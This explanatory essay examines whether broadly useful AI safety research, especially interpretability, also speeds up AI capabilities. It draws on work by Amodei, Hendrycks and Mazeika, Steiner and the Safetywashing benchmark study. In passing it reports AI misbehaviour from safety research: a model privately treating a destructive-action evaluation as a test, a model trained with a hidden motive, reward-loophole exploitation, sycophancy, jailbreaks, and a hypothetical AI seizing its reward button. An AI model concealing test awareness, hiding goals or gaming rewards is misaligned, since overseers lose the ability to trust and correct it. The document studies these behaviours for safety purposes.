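# Whether broadly useful AI safety research also makes AI more capable

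## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety research aims to lower the risk of serious harm from AI systems. Alignment research is the part that tries to make systems pursue what people intend. Most other AI research tries to raise *capabilities*, meaning how well a system performs across many tasks, such as reasoning, planning, coding and prediction. Both kinds of research use the same models and many of the same methods, and researchers disagree about how much safety work also speeds up capabilities work. They disagree in part about safety research that promises to help against every way an AI system could go wrong. Some people see that breadth as an advantage, while others see it as a warning sign, because research that broad probably works by improving how well people understand and control models, and developers can use the same improvement to build and deploy stronger ones.

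Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposes a tool with this kind of breadth in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. *Interpretability* research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Developers don't write a modern AI model line by line. They set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, and they can't describe in detail how the resulting system works. Amodei's long-run goal is a "brain scan" for these systems that would very probably catch a wide range of faults, including a tendency to deceive people or to seek power. It would also find the weak points that let users trick a model into giving help it should refuse, and Amodei hopes developers could then fix them systematically. He describes a rehearsal in which one team planted a fault in a model, such as a habit of exploiting a loophole in its task, and other teams had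 to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. A single tool would therefore help against deception, reward exploitation and misuse. The scan would also show the model's "cognitive strengths and weaknesses", which would be just as useful to an engineer with no interest in safety.

A partial version of the scan now exists. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn a model's activations into readable English. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes between taking in words and producing them. The method starts with three copies of a model. One stays frozen and supplies activations, another learns to turn an activation into a short text, and the last learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards close reconstructions, so the text has to carry the information in the activation.

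The researchers then read these texts during safety tests. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16% of the texts showed signs that Claude was treating the situation as a test, though it never said so in its answers. In an exercise with a model trained to have a hidden motive, auditors who had the tool found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, against less than 3% for auditors with other tools. These success rates are modest, and the texts sometimes contain made-up claims. The researchers also used the same tool for ordinary product debugging. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the tool helped them find the training data responsible.

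### The argument in four steps

The argument generalises from cases like this one.

1. Work that helps against every failure mode must act on something that all failure modes share.
2. What they share is how well people understand models, how well people can steer them, or how competent the AI doing the work is.
3. Each of these also helps developers to build stronger systems or to deploy the systems they have.
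4. So breadth is evidence of a *capabilities externality*, a capabilities gain that safety research causes as a side effect.

A remedy for problems with different causes, such as deception and misuse, can act on something that lies behind them all, or it can limit the damage after something has gone wrong. The idea that a universal remedy must act on something shared seems almost self-evident, but it leaves out the second kind. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists several principles of this second kind that engineers use in other dangerous industries, including giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task and making sure that no single agent can control or misuse the whole system alone. It also stresses safety culture, the attitudes of the people who build a system. All of these help against many failures at once, and none obviously makes a model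 smarter. The list of shared factors in the argument is therefore incomplete. The argument fits technical research on models much better than it fits management, law or security, and even for technical research it is a generalisation that will have exceptions.

The entry about competent AI covers the plan to hand safety research to AI systems. A system that is better at research in general could help with any failure mode its users choose to study, but they could just as easily use it to design its successor.

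Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan briefly defend the link from understanding to capabilities in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a forum post about the branch of interpretability that tries to work out a network's exact mechanisms. They argue that understanding a system better makes it easier to improve, much as a better grasp of biology led to better medicine. They admit that the history of AI fits this poorly so far, since most capability advances came from high-level insights plus trial and error. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers whose opinions they collected, adds that techniques for making networks easier to interpret often make them perform worse. So the link is a tendency, and it may grow stronger as interpretability improves.

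The conclusion is only that breadth is evidence that a project speeds up capabilities. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that 40 out of 100 safety projects speed up capabilities noticeably, and that 20 of those 40 are broad, compared with 10 of the other 60. Then 20 of the 30 broad projects speed up capabilities, so learning that a project is broad should raise one's estimate from 40% to about 67%. If broad projects were equally common in both groups, learning this would not change the estimate. The calculation also assumes that the projects really are broad. Grant applicants have a reason to describe narrow projects as broadly relevant, so a claim of breadth should raise the estimate less.

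### The terms

A *failure mode* is a particular way an AI system could go wrong, such as deceiving its users or exploiting flaws in its reward. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the phrase differently, for the conditions under which a safety technique stops working. Research has *broad safety relevance* if it helps against most or all failure modes, or if its advocates say that it does. Amodei's scan would have this property, but a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens would not, because it doesn't help against a model that cheats on its tasks.

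Hendrycks and Mazeika use truthfulness as an example of capabilities externalities. A model can become more truthful by being right more often. It can also become better calibrated, so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, or more honest, so that its statements match what it internally represents as true. Being right more often is a capability, so a researcher who tries to raise truthfulness as a whole may end up mostly making the model more capable. They advise working on calibration and honesty instead.

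*Human feedback training* moves a model towards outputs that people prefer, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and further training pushes the original model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the judges consistently favour harmless answers, the model gives more of them. Dung and Mai note that the same procedure also makes a model easier to use, because a model that has only learned to predict text tends to behave erratically and follow instructions badly. Human feedback training is therefore *dual-use*, meaning that people can use it to make AI safer and also to make it more powerful or more widely deployed.

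The *counterfactual effect* of a piece of research is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a safety team publishes a training trick that a commercial team would have found three months later, the counterfactual effect is that the trick is available three months earlier, however many products use it.

*Differential progress* is progress that advances safety more than it advances capabilities, compared with what would have happened anyway. A new way to detect deception that left a model's other abilities unchanged would be an example. The *safety-to-capabilities ratio* is the safety gained from a piece of research divided by the capabilities progress it causes. If two projects reduce risk equally, but one brings stronger systems forward by a day and the other by ten days, the first project's ratio is ten times higher.

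### Where differential progress comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea as "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. But he argued that societies can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so they should hold back the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, it would be better to have vaccines and sensors before biological weapons arrive. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite this paper when they urge safety researchers to improve safety "differentially".

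Bostrom wrote that some technologies are especially worth promoting because they help against "a broad range of threats", meaning threats to humanity in general rather than failure modes of AI. His leading example was superintelligence, and he also listed intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance. All four are general-purpose sources of power. The four-step argument would lead one to expect roughly this list, but Bostrom's advice is the opposite of the argument's.

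### Building and deploying

Safety research can advance AI in two ways, and treating them as one causes much confusion. First, it can help developers build more capable systems. Hobbhahn and Chan give the example of a tool that reliably detects whether a network has learned a certain concept. Engineers who want the network to learn that concept could use the tool to test changes to the training much faster. Second, safety research can help companies deploy existing systems. Amodei observes that lenders can't use opaque models to assess mortgages where the law requires an explanation for each decision. An interpretability tool that supplied the explanation would let lenders use a model without making it more capable.

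Wider deployment can also lead to stronger systems, since it brings in money that can pay for developing them. Deployment can have the same effect when AI laboratories use the systems for their own research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might progress beyond human level, raises the possibility that alignment difficulties will slow capabilities, because people can't make good use of uncontrollable systems for deployment or automated research. If that is right, a laboratory that learns to control the AI systems it uses for research can build stronger ones with their help.

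### A gain, its size and its harm

Critics of safety research make at least three different claims, often in the same breath. They may claim that breadth is evidence of some capabilities gain, or that the gain is large, or that the work is harmful on balance. Only the claim about evidence is the argument set out above. The others need premises of their own, and a little notation shows which ones. Let S be the amount by which a project directly reduces risk, C the capabilities progress it causes, and h the extra risk that each unit of such progress brings. Then

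change in total risk = (h × C) − S

The four-step argument gives a reason to think that C is above zero, but it doesn't estimate C and has no bearing on h. The project does net harm only if h × C is greater than S or, when C is above zero, if its safety-to-capabilities ratio, S divided by C, is lower than h. A project could have a large C and still be well worth doing. Hobbhahn and Chan give the example of interpretability, which may be worth pursuing even if it advances capabilities considerably, provided that deception is what would finally lead to catastrophe and nobody can solve it without understanding models' internal reasoning. Also, h doesn't have to be large, or even positive. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a more intelligent model may avoid failures more easily but can also do more damage, and they call the overall effect of capabilities on safety mixed.

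In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that alignment research produces a large capability gain and is harmful on balance, but he rests neither claim on the research being broadly useful. He grants that alignment researchers reduce certain kinds of risk, but argues that they make the commercial development of superhuman AI "far more tractable" and that their work will ultimately be counterproductive. His main example is human feedback training, which made ChatGPT polite enough for the public to welcome and so, in his account, helped start a race among AI companies. He says that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and that he desperately hopes he is wrong.

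Nielsen's step from the size of the gain to the harm depends on a separate belief that the danger lies in the destructive power advanced AI would give to whoever has it. If so, h is high even for well-aligned systems, because other groups will build versions without the safeguards. Someone who thinks the main danger is AI that escapes human control could accept everything Nielsen reports about ChatGPT and still conclude that alignment research is worth doing.

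Opinion on the argument divides roughly three ways. Some hold that understanding and control advance both safety and capabilities, and a commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* calls the two "all one tech tree". Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that researchers can measure safety gains separately from capabilities gains and should favour work that improves safety without improving capabilities. Others accept that broad safety research advances capabilities somewhat, but consider this effect small compared with both the gain in safety and the progress that the much larger number of capabilities researchers would make anyway.

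## The view that understanding and control serve safety and capabilities together

The commenter who called the field "all one tech tree" was probably Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The comment uses the same unusual test of understanding as an opinion signed "Lucius" in the post above it. A tech tree is a chart, familiar from strategy games, that shows which inventions a player needs before unlocking others. The commenter claims that the theory of neural networks has no separate branches for making AI capable and making it safe.

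### One tech tree

Bushnaq imagines a tool that lets people understand how AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, chooses its moves so completely that they could write the same algorithm by hand in the programming language C. He expects such a tool to bring large capabilities gains, and he thinks serious progress on alignment needs about that depth of understanding. He considers tools that fall far short of this "quite safe" but not much help with alignment. For tools in between, he sees "a roughly proportional relationship" between how well people understand a network and how well they can either align it or improve it. Some insights may favour one use a little, but he doubts that anyone could identify them in advance, and he expects that often this will become clear only years after publication.

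"Lucius" argues in his signed opinion that understanding could bring large gains because researchers found today's network designs "mostly through not-very-educated guesswork". He sees little sign that these designs come close to the best that current hardware and data allow. If they fall short, researchers who understood networks well enough to stop guessing could improve them a great deal. He also expects capabilities to come before alignment. In his view, aiming a powerful system at a chosen goal is probably harder than building one, so anyone who solves alignment will have worked out most of what goes into strong AI on the way, perhaps by accident.

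Bushnaq has more recently described a project that comes close to his own test. He and his colleagues split a small language model into pieces and have AI agents rewrite each piece as an ordinary computer program. They want short programs that accurately reproduce what each piece does, and they have started on the early layers of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. He suggests testing how general the resulting insights are by seeing whether agents that have read the programs get better at writing language models from scratch, which would measure understanding by the ability to build AI. But he doubts that, without a lot more time, researchers could turn the insights into an alignment technique that works on a superintelligence.

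A little algebra shows how much would follow if the proportion were exact. Let U be the understanding that a project adds, and suppose that the project reduces risk by a × U and advances capabilities by b × U. With h again standing for the extra risk that each unit of capabilities progress brings,

change in total risk = (h × b − a) × U

The bracket is the same for every project, so all such research is worth doing if it is negative, and the more powerful the better, while none is worth doing if it is positive. The safety-to-capabilities ratio is always a divided by b, so nobody can improve it by choosing a different topic. People can still choose who gets the results, which helps to explain why Bushnaq next discusses secrecy agreements and networks of trusted researchers.

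This view is hard to reconcile with the argument from breadth, although people often treat the two as one complaint. The argument from breadth depends on narrow projects differing from broad ones. On a strict reading of Bushnaq's comment, a narrow discovery about networks has the same ratio of safety to capabilities benefits as a broad one and is simply smaller. Someone who fully accepts the tech tree has little use for breadth as a warning sign, because they would expect every useful project to advance capabilities too.

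In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, longtime alignment researcher Nate Soares supports interpretability research and guesses that the field is not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But if it succeeds enough to matter, he expects it to "start stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us". He says little about why. One plausible reason is that an engineer can benefit from understanding a tenth of a network, while someone who has to rule out hidden deception may need to understand nearly all of it. Steady growth in understanding would then help capabilities earlier than safety, and research that stopped halfway would mainly have helped capabilities.

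The same difference gives critics of the tech tree an argument. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research shows what a system can do and improves its average performance, while alignment research has to show what nobody can make the system do, even in situations the tests left out. If a model passes 99.9% of its tests, a safety researcher most needs to know about the failures in the remaining 0.1%. An engineer might be happy with an interpretability tool that is right nine times out of ten, but an auditor looking for deception cares about the tenth case, and work on that case could be mostly safety work. Safety and capabilities work still overlap, since rare failures also cost money. For example, one bad step can ruin a job that an AI agent has worked on unattended for hours.

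Bushnaq draws a comparison with physics, writing that quantum mechanics doesn't neatly split into a branch for nuclear bombs and a branch for nuclear reactors. He is right about quantum mechanics, but the technologies that rely on it do partly separate. Control rods are for reactors and the shaped explosives that compress a core are for bombs, though a uranium enrichment plant can serve either. The comparison therefore supports Bushnaq's claim about the basic theory of neural networks, which was his subject, but gives much less support to the same claim about safety research as a whole.

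### Two kinds of dual use

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, turned the tech tree into a toy game in a 2023 forum post. Players unlock technologies faster when they already hold the prerequisites. The tree ends in several kinds of superintelligent AI, some good and some bad, and the hastiest researchers start building one as soon as any is available. The aim is to unlock a good one first, but other players want profit, pure knowledge, or the nearest superintelligence of either kind. Steiner calls a technology dual-use if it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad technologies. Whether researching it is wise depends on what the other players would do with it, so a discovery that is harmless in one research community can be dangerous in another.

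He separates two ways in which alignment research can be dual-use. *Inherent dual use* comes from designing an AI's motivations, since companies also want systems that do what people ask. His main example is human feedback training. *Instrumental dual use* comes from tools developed along the way. For example, an alignment plan might need a system that copes well with unusual inputs. Another group could then use the resulting robustness research to extend its own model to new domains while ignoring the rest of the plan. A comment under *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* points out that AI companies also learn what training does from experiments in alignment training.

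Steiner worries less about the inherent kind, because the danger there is tied to the quality of the alignment research. If someone designs a motivation system clever enough to make a bad AI feasible, it is presumably clever enough to use in a good AI too. He sees one large exception to this reasoning, which he illustrates with a system trained to get a person to press a reward button. While the system is weak, it earns its reward by doing what the person wants, which makes it commercially valuable. Once it is capable enough, it plans to take control of the button. A technique like this can make larger systems worth building before anyone knows how to build good ones.

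Instrumental tools lack this tie, since a robustness method, for example, works just as well in a system with bad goals. In the four-step argument's terms, better control is mostly inherent dual use and better understanding is mostly instrumental, so on Steiner's reasoning the argument should count more heavily against interpretability than against work on motivations. The two kinds can be hard to separate, though. Steiner mentions AutoGPT, a program that divides a job into subtasks and gives them to a language model. It depends on the model to carry out each subtask faithfully, so alignment becomes a component of a more powerful system.

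A commenter under Soares's post goes further, arguing that effective alignment research is powerful capability research "almost by definition", because being able to steer a powerful AI is itself a capability. That is true if "capability" includes steering, but it doesn't imply that the AI plans, codes or predicts any better. The commenter's example is more persuasive. Researchers studying how an AI could keep its goals while repeatedly improving itself might want to run self-improvement on a small scale in a closed environment. They would first have to make self-improvement work, and anyone who didn't care about preserving the goals could use what the researchers learned.

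Some companies also present safety and capabilities as inseparable. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls talking about them separately "a false dichotomy", on the grounds that the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. This reason concerns the models safety researchers need to work with, whereas Bushnaq's concerns what they discover. Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence, approaches the two "in tandem" and plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

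This view is convenient for both companies because they build AI, but neither holds it strictly. OpenAI also wants the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise, and Safe Superintelligence wants safety to stay ahead of capabilities. Both aims require that safety and capabilities can advance at different rates.

### A debugger for any model

The most practical version of the argument is that engineers work faster when they can see why something broke. Another commenter under Soares's post notes that interpretability, used as a debugger, is "basically general purpose". A participant in a related forum debate found it absurd that people build complex neural networks without the detailed debugging tools that graphics programmers take for granted.

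OpenAI once released a version of ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Expert testers had noticed before the release that its behaviour felt "off". In *On optimism for interpretability*, the interpretability company Goodfire suggests that good debugging tools might have let OpenAI trace that vague impression to particular changes in behaviour and find their cause. A safety researcher and a product manager would both want this fault fixed. The passage is a sales pitch and describes a hypothetical use of the tools, so it is better evidence of what customers want than of what the tools can do.

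A good debugger speeds up engineering only to the extent that diagnosis is what slows engineers down. In a hypothetical project where engineers spend a fifth of their time finding out what went wrong, a tool that makes diagnosis five times as fast would reduce the total time to 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84 of what it was. Even a perfect tool could save only a fifth of the total.

This limit wouldn't apply to an insight that leads to a better kind of network, but opinions differ on how likely interpretability is to produce one. *Some thoughts on mech interp* predicts that a mature field would be "very fruitful ground for algorithmic improvements", but reports that several people in the field disagree. In the discussion of Soares's post, one participant who used to doubt the connection had started to take it more seriously. As models grow, trial and error becomes more expensive, so researchers may turn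 to interpretability for ideas instead.

### How far breadth should move an estimate

How strongly a project's breadth should count against it depends on how often projects that raise capabilities are broad and how often other projects are. Nobody has measured either rate, so the following numbers are only an illustration.

Suppose that 30 out of 100 safety projects raise capabilities substantially, and that 60% of those 30 are broadly relevant, compared with 20% of the other 70. Then 32 projects are broadly relevant, of which 18 raise capabilities substantially and 14 don't. Learning that a project is broadly relevant increases the probability that it raises capabilities substantially from 30% to about 56%. Learning that it is narrow lowers that probability to about 18%, because 12 of the 68 narrow projects raise capabilities substantially.

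The result changes a good deal with the two rates. Keeping the starting point at 30%:

| Broad, among projects that raise capabilities | Broad, among the others | Chance that a broad project raises capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 56% |
| 90% | 20% | 66% |
| 60% | 5% | 84% |
| 60% | 40% | 39% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 22% |

When the second rate is higher than the first, breadth is mildly reassuring. The second rate can also affect the probability more. Even if every project that raised capabilities were broad, the probability would reach only 68% if 20% of the others were broad too. Anyone who treats breadth as a strong warning therefore has to show that projects without a capabilities gain are rarely broad. The effect also depends on the starting probability. If someone who believes in the tech tree starts at 95%, the rates in the first row raise the probability only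 to about 98%.

A commenter under *Interpretability externalities case study* gives a reason to think that the rates differ in the direction the argument requires, and comes closer than anyone else in these debates to treating breadth itself as the problem. The commenter objects to public research that is "powerful in too many directions". On this view, capabilities advances are easier to find than alignment advances, so researchers who explore a network without a particular target will mostly find ways to make models more capable. Researchers who study only what a model values would find less, but a larger share of it would bear on alignment. The commenter contrasts Anthropic's general study of transformers, the design behind most language models, with a smaller team's study of models' values, which produced a method of steering a model by adding numbers to its activations. These are only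 two cases, and the commenter says the comparison needs more work.

One person replying to this comment points out that if there are many easy ways to improve capabilities, finding another may add almost nothing, whereas a single workable method for a hard alignment problem could help enormously. The same person argues that ambitious research is more likely to help with problems that nobody could have targeted because nobody knew they existed. How often researchers find something is separate from how much difference it makes. The original comment gives some reason to expect the first rate in the table to be higher than the second, but no reason to think that the typical gain is large.

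The calculation also doesn't account for the size of each project's effect. Suppose that "substantially" means bringing stronger systems forward by at least a day, and that the 18 broad projects that meet this threshold each bring them forward by exactly one day, while the 12 narrow ones each do so by thirty days. A broad project is then about three times as likely as a narrow one to raise capabilities, but its average effect is roughly half a day, against more than five days for a narrow project. Such a pattern is plausible, since Hobbhahn and Chan expect a small number of findings to have most of the impact. Ranking projects by probability alone would not single out those few.

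### Exceptions in both directions

Some of the broadest help with AI safety, such as more time for research, doesn't involve changing a model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a simple theoretical model in which a developer is safe as long as its "safety range", the highest level of capability it can handle safely, stays above the level it has reached. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level for safety research. Competition also draws people and computing away from that research. A slower pace would give researchers more time to work on any failure mode, and it would delay capabilities instead of advancing them. This conclusion comes from a theoretical model and not from data, but it addresses OpenAI's point about needing capable systems to study, since researchers would have longer with those systems too.

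Better security is almost as broadly useful. Stopping thieves from copying a model makes misuse harder, and some of the same controls would hinder a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere. Incident reporting, like that used by airlines, helps with any failure that somebody notices, whatever caused it. Neither makes a model better at reasoning, but both have some commercial benefit. Engineers can use incident reports to decide what to fix, for example, and companies find it easier to sell a product once its faults are fixed.

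A defender of the four-step argument can set these cases aside, because the argument is mainly about technical research on models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) presents a harder case, a large technical toolkit for limiting a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence when it does safety-critical work. A system with less autonomy has fewer chances to pursue a hidden goal, to do damage through a misunderstanding, or to carry out a criminal's plan. Limiting autonomy therefore helps with a broad range of risks while making the system less capable. These methods are not always reliable, or competitive in practical use, so companies have a reason to avoid them. One of them, machine unlearning, suppresses a model's abilities in particular high-risk areas and also sacrifices some of their legitimate uses. Unlearning is narrow and reduces capabilities,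 as the argument from breadth predicts, but limits on autonomy do not fit that prediction.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is another kind of exception, because it tests a broad technique that acts directly on the model without an obvious gain in capabilities. The researchers added synthetic data to the material a model first learns from, in order to improve its general tendencies before any later training rather than to fix a single failure mode. This seemed to reduce general capabilities marginally, and the researchers hope to remove that loss with small adjustments. The result doesn't settle the matter, since other developers might use the same method to instil commercially useful tendencies, such as persistence on long tasks, though this is speculative.

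There are also exceptions in which narrow work has wide effects on capabilities. Asking a model to reason step by step started as a way of wording questions, most obviously useful for arithmetic and logic problems. It then improved answers on many other tasks, and developers later trained models to reason at length before answering. It would have looked narrow as safety research, since its main direct use there is to let people check the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A funder who screened out broadly useful safety projects would therefore have let it through.

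Broad work with no capabilities gain raises the second rate in the table, and narrow work with a large gain lowers the first. Both kinds of exception make breadth a weaker signal. How much weaker depends on how common they are, which a handful of examples can't show.

### Breadth without a mechanism

Funders usually see only a claim that the research is broadly useful. Applicants may overstate its breadth because they want the grant, or because they have never worked out how the research would help with any failure mode.

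*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that interpretability often pursues too many objectives at once and that it would be better to work on each directly. The writer recalls giving a talk on the different ways AI could cause disaster, followed by a presentation on interpretability. A listener then asked, "I don't understand, what's the point of doing this?" One listener's confusion proves little, but the question is fair to ask of any research recommended against every risk. The critic of broad research who commented under *Interpretability externalities case study* similarly asks, "How would we solve alignment by not going through a concrete problem?"

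Such claims greatly weaken the inference. Of the 100 invented projects, 32 are really broad and 68 are not. Suppose that half of those 68 also claim to be broad because nobody has specified a mechanism, and that they raise capabilities as often as the other half. Then 66 projects claim to be broad, and 24 of them raise capabilities. A claim of breadth now increases the probability that a project raises capabilities from 30% to only 36%, rather than 56%. If vague projects are less likely than most to achieve anything, the effect can vanish. If two of the 34 vague projects raise capabilities instead of six, the probability is 20 out of 66, or about the original 30%.

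The same vagueness weakens the case for a safety benefit. A project with no clear plan for reducing deception or misuse may not affect either of them, or capabilities. In that case, critics who expect it to advance capabilities and supporters who expect it to improve safety would both be inferring too much from the word "broad".

So it makes sense to ask how safety research would work before drawing any conclusion from how broadly useful it is. Amodei's brain scan would, in outline, work by reading a model's internal states, where deception, power-seeking and exploitable weak points should all leave traces. Steiner suggests also asking whether other people would want to use such research, and how they would use it for purposes unrelated to alignment. Most AI developers would want the scan, and they would use it to find out why their products fail.

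## The view that safety gains can be measured apart from capabilities gains

Even someone who knows how a piece of research works has to guess how much it will advance capabilities. Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors think that researchers should measure this instead, and that they can settle how much safety and capabilities overlap by testing one method at a time. On this view, researchers can use the four-step argument to decide where to look for a capabilities externality, but not to show that there is one.

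### Two measurements for each method

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the idea with three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants a better score on some safety metric. Model B scores better than A on that metric and has the same general capabilities. Model C also scores better than A, but is more capable too. If the researcher reports only the safety metric, B and C can look equally good. But B is more clearly an improvement in safety, because C's extra capabilities could help or harm, and its better safety score may be due entirely to them.

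Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommend measuring how much any new method improves the safety metric and how much it changes a standard measure of capabilities, such as reward in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These measurements are rough substitutes for S, the direct reduction in risk, and C, the capabilities progress, since nobody knows how much sooner a one-point gain in ImageNet accuracy brings stronger systems. But a researcher can at least use them to judge whether the result is more like model B or model C.

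Their main example is anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike those a model was trained on. They plotted the ImageNet accuracy of image classifiers against how well they detected anomalies. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones were also better at detection. A researcher could therefore raise the detection score by training a more accurate classifier, but Hendrycks and Mazeika give no credit for that, because detection would have improved anyway as classifiers got better. The plot also shows that detection can improve without a substantial gain in accuracy. This counts against the strictest version of the tech-tree view, on which every project has the same ratio of safety to capabilities benefits.

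Anomaly detection is also broadly useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika list eight speculative ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they think anomaly detection could help with four of them: AI-built weapons, systems that exploit flaws in their objectives, unexpected new abilities, and deception. They give it their top rating for importance, and by their definition a problem is more important if it influences many existential failure modes rather than one. They assess capabilities externalities separately, so a broadly useful project can pass or fail that test. Anomaly detection seems to pass, which makes it an exception to the four-step argument that is supported by measurements, but it is only one example and the measurements cover only image classifiers.

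They also defend research that doesn't fix any particular failure mode. Older methods of accident analysis traced a disaster to one root cause, but complex systems often fail through feedback loops and many small contributing factors. Research that makes safety features cheaper, for example, encourages future developers to include more of them. Such broad research can still be specific if the researchers can name the factor they hope to change.

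To help researchers apply these ideas, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a fifteen-question form for authors to fill in about their own papers, in which no single answer is meant to be decisive. The first eight questions concern how the work would reduce risk, either directly or through contributing factors. The next six concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Authors have to describe one way their work could speed up capabilities or bring forward the dangers. They tick a box if it helps research towards any of a long list of general goals, including reasoning, planning, efficiency and following clear instructions. They tick another if general intelligence or education strongly predicts how well people do at the task. The last question is for any other comments.

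### From methods to benchmarks

A safety metric is a poor guide if developers can raise it just by making models more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2024) checked how far commonly used safety benchmarks have this problem. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capabilities improvements as progress on safety, which a company might do for its reputation or a researcher to win a grant.

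Their method has three steps.

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each capabilities benchmark. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the first principal component, which is the set of weights on the benchmarks that best spreads the models out. A model's weighted total is its capabilities score.
3. For each safety benchmark, compare the ranking of models by safety with their ranking by capabilities score. The Spearman correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Higher safety scores always mean safer.

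They applied this to 26 chat models and separately to 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text. They used twelve capabilities benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The first principal component accounted for about 71% of the variance among chat models and 78% among base models, so a single number summarises a model's capabilities fairly well.

A small example with five invented models shows how the calculation works:

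| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Facts quiz | Resisting flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45 | −1.43 | 35 | 80 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | −1.62 | 30 | 70 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 0.00 | 50 | 75 |
| 4 | 60 | 55 | 1.12 | 48 | 60 |
| 5 | 70 | 60 | 1.93 | 70 | 55 |

Maths and knowledge are the capabilities benchmarks here. The first principal component of two positively correlated benchmarks gives them equal weight, so the capabilities score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2. Model 1's rescaled scores are −1.32 and −0.71, so its capabilities score is −1.43.

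If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models with no ties, then

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

With five models, the rank correlation is 1 minus the sum of d² divided by 20, where d is the difference between a model's capabilities rank and its rank on the safety test. On the facts quiz, only Models 3 and 4 swap ranks, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. On resisting flattery, the sum is 34 and the correlation is −0.7. The developer of Model 5 could advertise its excellent result on the facts quiz as a safety achievement without having done any safety work.

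Ren and colleagues found the same variety among real benchmarks. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
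| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
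| WMDP (biosecurity) | Knows less that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues call correlations below 0.4 low. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined had high correlations. The table includes QuALITY because researchers use it in experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

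The more capable models did better on about half of the safety benchmarks, but they were more sycophantic and knew more about weapons. These results suggest that greater capability does not fix every safety problem, so a technique that helped against every failure mode would have to do something besides make models more capable.

The results also ran against intuition. Similar verbal arguments apply to coping with trick questions and resisting jailbreaks, yet ANLI, a benchmark of trick questions, had a correlation of 0.82 with capabilities, while all the jailbreak tests had negative correlations. Ren and colleagues conclude that "abstract top-down verbal arguments with multiple deductive steps" are a bad way to predict how safety relates to deep learning. The four-step argument is one of these. Their evidence is a good reason not to use that argument to judge a particular project, but it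 doesn't test whether broad projects have larger externalities on average.

### Taking truthfulness apart

The data are also relevant to Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposal to split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Despite its name, TruthfulQA mostly tracked general capabilities. How closely calibration tracked them depended heavily on the formula used to measure it.

A common formula is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's probabilities and what turns out to be true. Lower is better. Ren and colleagues show that it combines two things. If c is the confidence a model states and p is how often it is right when it states that confidence, then

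Brier score = average of (c − p)² + average of p × (1 − p)

The (c − p)² term measures calibration, while the p × (1 − p) term shrinks as a model approaches perfect accuracy. Suppose one model always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always states 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, so the more accurate model wrongly appears better calibrated.

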